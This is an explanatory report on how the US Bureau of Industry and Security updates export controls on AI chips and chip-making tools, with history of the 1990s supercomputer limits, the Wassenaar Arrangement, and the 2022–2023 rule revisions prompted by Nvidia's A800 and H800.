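# Regular updates to US export controls on AI chips and chip-making tools during the US–China trade dispute

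## What an export-control update is and how one is issued

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government license to send the most powerful AI chips, or the most advanced chip-making machines, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers this requirement and the other US export controls on civilian and "dual-use" goods (those with both commercial and military uses). A data-center chip whose speed exceeds a numerical limit needs a license, but many slower ones do not. Chips improve every year, so a limit set in 2022 no longer has the same effect in 2026, and BIS has to keep amending its rules. Since 2025, it has had to do this while the White House has bargained with Beijing over tariffs and rare earths, and the chip controls have become part of that bargaining.

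An update is an amendment to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Some updates tighten the controls and others loosen them. BIS gets its power to amend the EAR mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense authorization bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes ECRA as one of several export statutes, but ECRA is the one BIS cites when it changes the chip rules. ECRA also covers "reexports", meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip can remain under US control long after it has left the United States.

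### The parts of a rule that an update can change

A chip control specifies which chips need an export license, for which destinations, uses and buyers, and how strictly officials will review applications. BIS can amend any of these without changing the others.

The technical part of an update is choosing which chips to control. Every item on the EAR's list of controlled goods has a classification number. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The 3A090 entry sets out how fast a chip may be before the license requirement applies, though speed is not quite the only test. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted chips by three criteria: total performance, performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers.

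US export rules sort countries into groups. The important one is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under US arms embargoes, including China. In October 2023, BIS extended a requirement from China and Macau to the rest of D:5 and several dozen other countries, because buyers had been using third countries to get chips. In November 2026, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the same reason.

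A control on end use depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. An ordinary part may need a license if the seller knows that it will go into a Chinese supercomputer or a factory for advanced chips. A control on end users applies to named organizations. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, and it can add a company by issuing one short rule.

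Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, so listing a company would achieve little if foreign factories could supply it freely. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. Congress spelled out the rule's structure in a 2024 law on exports to Iran. A foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is bound for the destination in question and is either the direct product of specified US technology or software or made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. BIS used a version of this rule in October 2023, when it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. After that, a foreign foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) needed a US license to send those firms the chips it made for them.

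An update can also change the policy for judging license applications while leaving the license requirement in place. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they start with no fixed position. In January 2026, BIS moved a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It changed nothing else for these chips, so the H200 still needed a license for China. BIS estimated in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would receive 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

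### Measuring a chip

BIS expresses a chip's speed as total processing performance, or TPP. The formula, which Compute Law Blog takes from the regulations, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second, summed over all its processing units. In a multiply-accumulate operation, which makes up most of an AI chip's work, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' data sheets usually do this too, so one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length without doubling it.

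Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, or 312 × 16 = 4,992. That is 4 percent over the limit of 4,800 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in 2022. The formula includes bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. At 8 bits, the A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8 = 4,992).

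The Bureau of Industry and Security has also updated the measure itself. The 2022 rule multiplied bits by trillions of operations, but a commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. In its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the agency agreed and switched to total processing performance (TPP), which it had worked out with one of its technical advisory committees, but kept the figure of 4,800.

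Performance density came in with the same rule:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and "applicable" limits the count to silicon made with advanced processes. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 6.0. If a manufacturer cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the limit, and a customer could buy two to get roughly the equivalent of an A100. But each half would also have half the area, so its density would still be about 6.0, and a density limit would cover chips that a TPP limit alone would miss. The drawback is that outsiders cannot always calculate a chip's density. CSET could not do so for some chips because it could not find their die area.

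### From draft to Federal Register

BIS staff normally write the draft. They can draw on public comments on the previous rule, their own experience of enforcing it and what allied governments have told them. They can also consult committees of outside technical experts, which ECRA directs the Commerce Secretary to appoint. But the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI).

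Other departments then review the draft. Under the *Additional authorities* section of the U.S. Code (text at FindLaw), the Commerce Secretary acts in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and the President also relies on the Director of National Intelligence. The consultation clause sets no deadline, so if one department wants a tighter limit and another wants to wait, someone in the White House has to settle the disagreement.

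The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews rules that count as "significant" under Executive Order 12866. The January 2026 rule on the H200 counted as significant. A November 2026 rule did not, though it postponed Entity List restrictions on companies at least half owned by listed firms until January 2027, as part of the trade truce with China. Before any amendment, the President must also notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and explain why it is being made. This requirement includes no waiting period and gives the committees no veto.

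BIS then files the finished text with the Office of the Federal Register, which puts it on public inspection and, some days later, prints it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. These steps can happen very quickly. BIS dated its press release on the remote-access rule Sunday, November 15, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the text went on public inspection that Monday, and the rule was printed and took effect that Thursday, so companies had three days to read 132 pages. The rule on affiliates also moved quickly. BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) at 4:15 on a Thursday afternoon, and it took effect the following Monday, the day the earlier suspension was due to expire.

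BIS can give exporters more time to comply by setting a compliance date later than the date a rule takes effect. A chip rule in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on January 16, 2025, but exporters had until January 31 to meet its new requirements.

The public comments on most of these rules after they take effect. For example, comments on a remote-access rule that has been in force since November are due by January 19, 2027. BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and answered them one by one a year later in two new rules. Some of the answers corrected mistakes. The 2022 text had imposed a national-security control on certain computer technology for every country except Canada, which BIS said it had never intended.

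### Rules without prior notice, and requirements without rules

For most federal rules, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments, and wait before the final version takes effect. ECRA exempts export controls from these requirements in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* (2024). It also exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on court review, so a chipmaker that thinks a limit is arbitrary cannot bring the usual suit to have a judge strike it down.

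BIS can issue an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered any comments, or a final rule that does not invite comments. Other agencies often reserve interim final rules for "emergencies and other times of need", a phrase from the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS ordinarily uses them for chip controls, and did so in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, January 2025 and November 2026.

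BIS defends this practice as a way to prevent stockpiling. When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked for a longer delay before such rules take effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making tools and stock up on parts for supercomputers. That argument seems right for rules that tighten controls. It is also a reason not to announce the dates of future updates, because a buyer who expects a tighter limit in October can place a large order in September. But buyers have no reason to stockpile before controls are loosened, and BIS relied on the same exemption in January 2026, when it eased the policy on the H200 with no prior notice and no request for comments.

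Issuing rules quickly also causes problems, as commenters described in 2022. One wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate sales to be safe. Another contacted BIS shortly after the rule was published and found that the agency did not seem ready to explain it. BIS disagreed that the rule was too complex but then simplified the calculation.

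The exemption in ECRA lets BIS publish an update as soon as the departments and the White House agree on it, so legal procedure is a poor explanation for a late update. The delay has to come from drafting the update, from having too few staff to draft it, or from reaching agreement.

BIS can also impose a license requirement without publishing anything. ECRA allows it to tell exporters that they need a license "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation. In an individual notice, known as an is-informed letter, BIS names the products and destinations for which one company now needs a license. A competitor with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets its own letter, and the public may learn of the requirement only if the company or the government discloses it. The letter is a very effective way to stop one product quickly, but it gives the rest of the industry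 no guidance for planning.

A milder instrument is guidance, in which BIS explains how it interprets a rule without changing the text. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips bound for any company headquartered in a D:5 country, including that company's operations elsewhere. BIS had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce a broader worldwide rule, and it clarified in the guidance that this license requirement predated that rule and still applied.

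### Why a fixed limit ages

The effects of a fixed performance limit change as chips get faster. The limit of 4,800 was just below the performance of the A100, which was close to the best chip available when Nvidia launched it. As newer chips improve, the same limit leaves Chinese buyers further behind, which BIS may welcome, but it also begins to cover products that nobody had in mind, such as high-end gaming cards and the general-purpose processors in CSET's study. Chinese-made chips also improve. Congress wrote in ECRA that one country's controls are generally less effective when the goods are widely available elsewhere, and once Chinese factories can supply chips of a given speed in quantity, an American limit at that speed mostly costs American firms sales. BIS was aware of this in 2023, when it asked the public for information on what Chinese suppliers could make.

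Manufacturers also design products to fall just within the limits. This is legal, and a company that has lost a large market has every reason to build the best product the rule still allows. The 2022 rule made this easier because it controlled a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on speed and one on the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A maker could lower the data rate and keep the speed. BIS responded by dropping the data-rate test and adding performance density, which its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Commenters quoted in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) similarly warned that foreign makers of chip-making tools would "design out" US parts so that their machines fell outside the EAR altogether.

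Buyers also find routes that the rule does not cover. A Chinese company can order chips through a subsidiary or middleman in another country. It can also rent chips abroad over the internet, so that no controlled item enters China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the subsidiary route in October 2023, and in the same package it asked for comments on the risks of rented computing. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three years and one month later. It requires licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and applies above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 2,400 A100s.

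Controls become outdated in different ways, and each needs a different fix. If chips have simply become faster, BIS can change a number, and it could easily do that every year. If a product is designed to fall below the limit, BIS may need a new metric, as it did in 2023. If buyers find a new route, BIS has to add countries or an end use to the rule, which takes longer to write and gives foreign governments more to object to. Regular revisions to the 4,800 figure would not have addressed the use of rented chips.

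### What the law requires about timing

ECRA sets no dates or intervals for updating export controls. Its statement of policy, in section 4811 of the U.S. Code, calls for "an efficient process" to "regularly update the controls" and for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely". The firmest wording requires the government to evaluate "on an ongoing basis" how its controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness. That clause does not require it to evaluate whether a limit still keeps the intended chips out of China.

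Section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Secretary to report to Congress by December 31 each year on how the department carried out the act in the preceding fiscal year, including how the controls affected exports. A later amendment, which the law firm Akin Gump describes in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, added a yearly report on license applications for sales to companies in embargoed countries that are on the Entity List or a related military list. Neither report requires the secretary to change the limits on chips.

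The timetable for updates is a matter of policy. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS committed to reviewing the controls "on a regular basis" and changing them "as warranted", including the numerical limits. Based on press reports at the time, the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told clients in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) to expect updates at least once a year. No statute required that administration or the next one to keep to such a schedule.

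## Two earlier schedules: 1990s computers and the Wassenaar list

The US government updated export limits on computing power on a schedule long before AI chips existed. In July 1999, President Bill Clinton told his advisers to recommend updates to the controls on exported computers every six months, and the limits changed at about that pace for the next year and a half. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has kept to a schedule for much longer. Its 42 members revise a shared control list every December. The computer updates are a precedent for loosening controls on schedule. Wassenaar revisions also tighten controls, though they have been a weaker precedent since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

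### Computer limits and country tiers

From 1991, US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Commerce Department required a license for exports above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress. Those were supercomputer speeds at the time. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

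In January 1996, the department sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. Close allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe were in Tier 1 and could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2 included much of South America and Southeast Asia, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Its limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The United States allowed almost no exports to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

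The distinction between civilian and military buyers was hard to enforce. A Russian nuclear weapons center reportedly got 16 IBM computers by evading the license requirement. A Sun Microsystems computer reportedly ended up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha after one of Sun's Hong Kong distributors sold it without a license.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997, Congress required companies to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within 10 days, the company needed a license. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, warned that the notices "could create a bureaucratic logjam". But a Commerce official told Congress that such exports came to about two computers a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New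 U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*.

The act also slowed changes to the controls. The president could set a new notice level, but it took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress justifying it. The report had to address whether other countries sold computers of that speed, all the militarily significant uses such computers could have, and how those uses would affect US national security, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. Moving a country out of Tier 3 required a separate report and a 120-day wait.

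### Reviews every six months

By mid-1999, consumer products were approaching the export limits. At a briefing on July 1, an official of the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, said that a PlayStation due out that holiday season would need a license unless the limits rose. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, made the same argument about business computers, of which manufacturers expected to sell 5 million the following year. He also set out the six-month reviews and asked Congress to cut the 180-day wait to one month.

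The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the Tier 2 limit to 20,000 MTOPS that August and told exporters to expect a further rise in six months, to between 32,000 and 36,000. The limit announced in February 2000 was 33,000.

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
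| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit; merged with Tier 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000, from March 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 |

Every change to a limit in the table is an increase. The Tier 3 limit for civilians rose 27-fold in about six years.

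The congressional wait applied to the notice level, so the bureau could raise the civilian limit at once while exporters kept filing notices at the old level. In the first two rounds, the bureau raised the military limit only when the notice level rose. The reviews and the wait each took about six months, so the notice level was always one round behind. The level of 6,500 MTOPS took effect on January 23, 2000, nine days before the administration announced the next level.

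Computer exporters supported a shorter wait, but officials responsible for the security side of the controls had serious concerns, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The notice level of 28,000, set by an August 2000 rule (Federal Register, 2000), did not take effect until late February 2001. Its replacement, 85,000, was subject to only the 60-day wait and took effect on March 20, so the 28,000 level applied for only about three weeks.

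The industry pressed for these increases throughout. The Computer & Communications Industry Association praised the July 1999 decision the day Clinton announced it (CCIA, 1999). Six months later, Dan Hoydysh, who ran the Washington office of the computer maker Unisys and co-chaired the lobbying group Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, was asking for more. Computerworld's *ITI pushes further export control relaxation* reports his complaint that adjustments every six months barely kept pace with new products.

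The regular updates Clinton had promised did not continue after he left office. During his presidency, the gaps between announcements were seven, six and five months. George W. Bush's administration took almost a year to announce its first change, and did so after a letter from Hoydysh's coalition.

### Were the increases justified?

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reviewed the increases and repeatedly found the reasoning behind them poor. The administration argued mainly from foreign availability, meaning that buyers could get the same machines elsewhere. But in its September 1998 report *Export Controls*, GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries.

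GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system "ineffective" because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. The Tier 3 limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, and engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts. Clusters were harder to run than single machines, but India, a Tier 3 country, already had them.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS drew the most detailed criticism. Bush's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten companies that Bush's report named as makers of these servers, and only Unisys was producing any as of May 2002. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also told the auditors that the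 department lacked the resources for such studies. Defense officials said the figure was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, rather than on the computers' military uses. Machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

The Commerce Department rejected these findings, saying it had reviewed the market and consulted other agencies and governments. It did not give the auditors the market analysis it said it had done, so their complaint about the evidence seems fair. It is harder to judge whether the old limit could have held. The State Department argued that clusters had made computers of this speed impossible to control, and GAO itself had written something similar in 2000. The Defense Department argued the opposite in an October 2001 analysis, saying that a cluster does not perform as well as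 a single high-performance machine.

Officials and auditors agreed that MTOPS had become a bad measure. Stanford researchers had reached that conclusion in a 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The government then raised the limits five times before changing the measure. One obstacle was that Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 act, and Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require changing the law.

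The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, came into use on April 24, 2006. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the old formula overrated systems built from ordinary processors compared with specialized "vector" supercomputers, and exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate it. The new formula adds up the contributions of all the processors in a computer:

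Adjusted Peak Performance = sum of (weight × 64-bit floating-point operations per second, in trillions)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 ordinary processors, each performing 0.0052 trillion operations per second, scores 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024, or about 1.6. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. That suited a control aimed at scientific supercomputers, but unlike TPP, this measure leaves out operations on shorter numbers, which make up most of an AI chip's work. For years, frequent reviews had changed the threshold but kept a measure that few people trusted.

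The reporting requirement outlasted the measure. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions. When Wassenaar members raised the computer limit in December 2009, the change still required a report to Congress, which the president sent in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. In 2017, President Trump delegated these reports to the Commerce Secretary.

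### The Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which does not include China, replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. A CoCom member could block another member's export, but Wassenaar members only agree on what belongs on the list, and each decides under its own law whether to approve a sale. An experts group works on the list during the year, and the members adopt changes by consensus at a plenary meeting in Vienna in December.

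A decision in Vienna has no direct effect on American exporters until BIS writes it into the EAR. The list has an annual date for changes, but BIS has none for adopting them, and the time it takes has varied a great deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) adopted the new measure of computer performance less than five months after the December 2005 plenary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) put a December 2002 change into force a full year after the members had agreed to it.

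The United States made that 2002 change before the rest of the group. When Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January, the other members' limit was still 28,000, and they adopted the American figure only at the end of the year. Until then, American companies could sell a wider range of computers without a license than their foreign competitors could. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make it harder to reach consensus on other controls.

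Consensus gives every member a veto, and Russia's has been a serious obstacle since 2022. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, reports in its review of 2025 that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the list. Russia has also held up new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it, an idea that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one".

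The lists are still updated annually. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated them again that year. SIPRI describes the updates across the export-control regimes as incremental. Members can still make changes that Russia accepts, but these are unlikely to include the most contested technologies.

### Controls outside Wassenaar

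The United States and several like-minded governments responded by adopting matching controls under their own laws, as the Netherlands and Japan had already done for some chip-making tools. BIS formalized this approach in an interim final rule that took effect on September 6, 2024. The rule covers quantum computers and their components, some advanced chip-making equipment, metal 3D printing equipment, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls, Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) notes that this technology can produce high-performance chips for supercomputers.

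The rule requires a license for these items worldwide but exempts countries that control the same items themselves. Arnold & Porter's *Semiconductor Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing* (2024) identifies the exemption as License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls"). BIS keeps a table of the qualifying countries and the items covered for each. A government that wants license-free trade in quantum computers therefore has a reason to adopt equivalent controls, and BIS can add it to the table without the agreement of Russia or any other Wassenaar member. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor* quotes the agency's aim of "harmonizing controls with like-minded countries" and eventually making the controls multilateral.

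According to Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), BIS also gave companies until November 5 to comply with certain quantum controls on shipments to specified allied countries. The delay applied to most Wassenaar members but not to Russia.

The European Commission also updated the EU control list in September 2026, adding the Wassenaar decisions of 2025 and other commitments that EU member states had accepted within the arrangement. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the new entries include some advanced computing chips, single-wafer cleaning equipment, and equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography.

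By acting outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, these governments avoid its veto but also lose its annual December deadline for decisions. Each adopts controls when its own procedures and politics allow. The EU's 2026 update came nine months after the Vienna plenary. A company that operates in several of these countries may face the same control on different dates.

### Why loosening was easier to schedule

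The computer reviews had industry support because every month that a limit stayed unchanged, more products crossed it and more companies had a reason to complain. Hoydysh's coalition would have noticed if officials had missed a review. Under a schedule for tightening controls, the same companies gain from every month of delay. Security agencies and members of Congress may want the update, but they don't lose sales when it is late.

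Advance notice was also harmless in 1999, because buyers have no reason to stockpile before a limit rises. As worded, the 1997 act's waiting period applied to any new notice level, higher or lower, and the reports to Congress had to be unclassified. A president who wanted to lower the level would therefore have had to publish the new figure at least two months before it took effect, which would have given buyers time to stockpile.

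The risk of stockpiling is smaller than it seems for some goods. Wassenaar publishes its lists, so buyers can learn of a newly controlled item months before member governments write it into law, and those governments have tolerated this gap for decades. Stockpiling matters more for AI chips, which a customer can order in bulk and use quickly, than for specialized machines that take a long time to build and install.

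Agreement is another condition that is harder to meet. The United States could raise the computer limits without any foreign government's consent, and buyers in China and Russia had no reason to object. Wassenaar members added items to their list on an annual schedule, but only when no member used its veto. The arrangements outside Wassenaar include only governments that already want the controls, which makes agreement easier but coverage narrower.

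Choosing the number may be the least obvious difficulty. When officials were loosening limits, they could base the number on what the market offered. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) says the limit should be set just above what a risky buyer could obtain from non-US suppliers. That test can show when a limit has become too low to work, but not how much computing power would be dangerous for such a buyer to have. An agency that wants to lower a limit has to know how much is dangerous, and for that it needs the analysis of military uses that Congress demanded in 1997. By GAO's account, neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration adequately supplied that analysis.

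## October 2022 to October 2023: the first yearly update

BIS released its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022 and revised them on October 17, 2023. The day before the revision, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. The 2023 revision mainly tightened controls, unlike the computer reviews of 1999 and 2000. On the day of its release, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that broad controls without allied support could push foreign customers toward other suppliers.

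### The two-part test

The October 2022 rule required a license to send the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and officials were to refuse most applications. It also restricted chip-making tools, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and the help that Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China. BIS put the tool controls into force immediately and the chip controls two weeks later, on October 21.

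The Bureau of Industry and Security required a license only for chips that reached two limits at once. The first was 4,800 for a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip could reach it with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for data exchanged with other chips.

It made sense for the rule to consider transfer speed, because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another. Chips with fast links are especially suited to such networks, as Fortune (2023) explained in an article on Nvidia's sales in China. But a manufacturer could take a chip outside the rule just by slowing its links.

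### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. On November 7, 2022, a month after BIS issued the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version with a rate of 400. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that two large Chinese server makers were advertising the A800, one of them in a product it had previously promoted with the A100. The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600, and Nvidia's spokesperson said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

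Nvidia had some warning of the rule, because in late August 2022 the US government told it to stop selling the A100 to China without a license. Nvidia said this put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. The A800 went into production in the third quarter, around the time BIS was finishing the rule.

In March 2023, Nvidia announced the H800, an export version of its newer H100. The cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Tom's Hardware, citing a Chinese industry source who spoke to Reuters, put the H800's transfer rate at about half the H100's.

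Opinions differed on how much the slower links mattered. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 was a clear downgrade for a data center that used thousands of chips together. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis judged that both export versions performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work. BIS similarly concluded in its 2023 rule that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

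### A year of revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on the 2022 rule into early 2023 and worked with its technical advisory committees on new chip limits. Some commenters wanted narrower controls. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule would shut out basic US products and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace them. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that other countries did not match. It narrowed or clarified several provisions but widened the controls on AI chips.

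The revision could have come months earlier. At a London conference on September 28, 2023, Andre Hermsen, chief compliance officer of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, said that BIS had been promising since March to publish the new rules "within the next couple of weeks". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Official Says Updated Chip Controls Coming in October* reports that BIS adviser Liz Abraham told the same conference to expect them in October.

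BIS sent the chip rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on October 10, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sends Final Version of Oct. 7 Chip Rule for Interagency Review*. By then there was talk that the administration would extend the controls to more AI chips. BIS released the rule a week later, so the formal White House review accounted for little of the delay, and most of it must have come from drafting the rule and getting agreement on it.

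The twelve-month interval looks partly accidental. If BIS had published the first update in March or April, as ASML was led to expect, the interval would have been about six months.

### The new limits

BIS dropped the transfer-speed limit, kept the speed limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and added a limit on performance density. A data-center chip now needed a license for China if it met either of these conditions:

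- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more

BIS also created a notification procedure for data-center chips just below these limits, a range officials called the "gray zone". It applied to chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also applied to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

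The scores in this table come from Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Export to China, 2022 rule | Export to China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | License | License |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | License | License |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No chip license | License |
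| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | No chip license | License |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | No chip license | Notification |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | No chip license | No chip license |

The H800 is the clearest example of a chip that the revision newly covered. It was nearly as fast as the H100 in AI work, so its TPP would have been close to 15,832, more than three times the limit. Only its slower links had kept it outside the 2022 rule. Once BIS stopped counting transfer speed, Nvidia needed a license to sell it in China.

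The new rule would have covered the A800 and H800 even without the density limit, although officials told reporters that this limit would capture them. The A800's total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 was already above 4,800, so dropping the transfer-speed limit was enough to cover it.

The density limit matters for modern chips with a TPP below 4,800, such as Google's TPU v4. BIS could have lowered the TPP limit to 1,600 for every chip, but CSET points out that this would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and consumer gaming cards. Older chips do fewer operations per square millimeter, so the V100 stayed outside the controls despite a TPP above 1,600.

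BIS exempted chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 if they were not designed or marketed for data centers. For such chips above that figure, including the one in Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, exporters only had to notify BIS.

BIS set both main limits just below the scores of the A100, a chip from 2020. It had changed what it measured because Nvidia had found a way around the old test, but it kept the same chip as its reference point. It did not reassess how much computing power China should be able to buy in 2023.

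### The notification procedure

To ship a gray-zone chip to China, an exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other export-control agencies then had 25 calendar days to review the sale, after which BIS either gave the exporter a confirmation number or told it that it needed a license instead. Sales to military users did not qualify. CSET describes the procedure as an expedited license and notes that the standard for approval was unknown.

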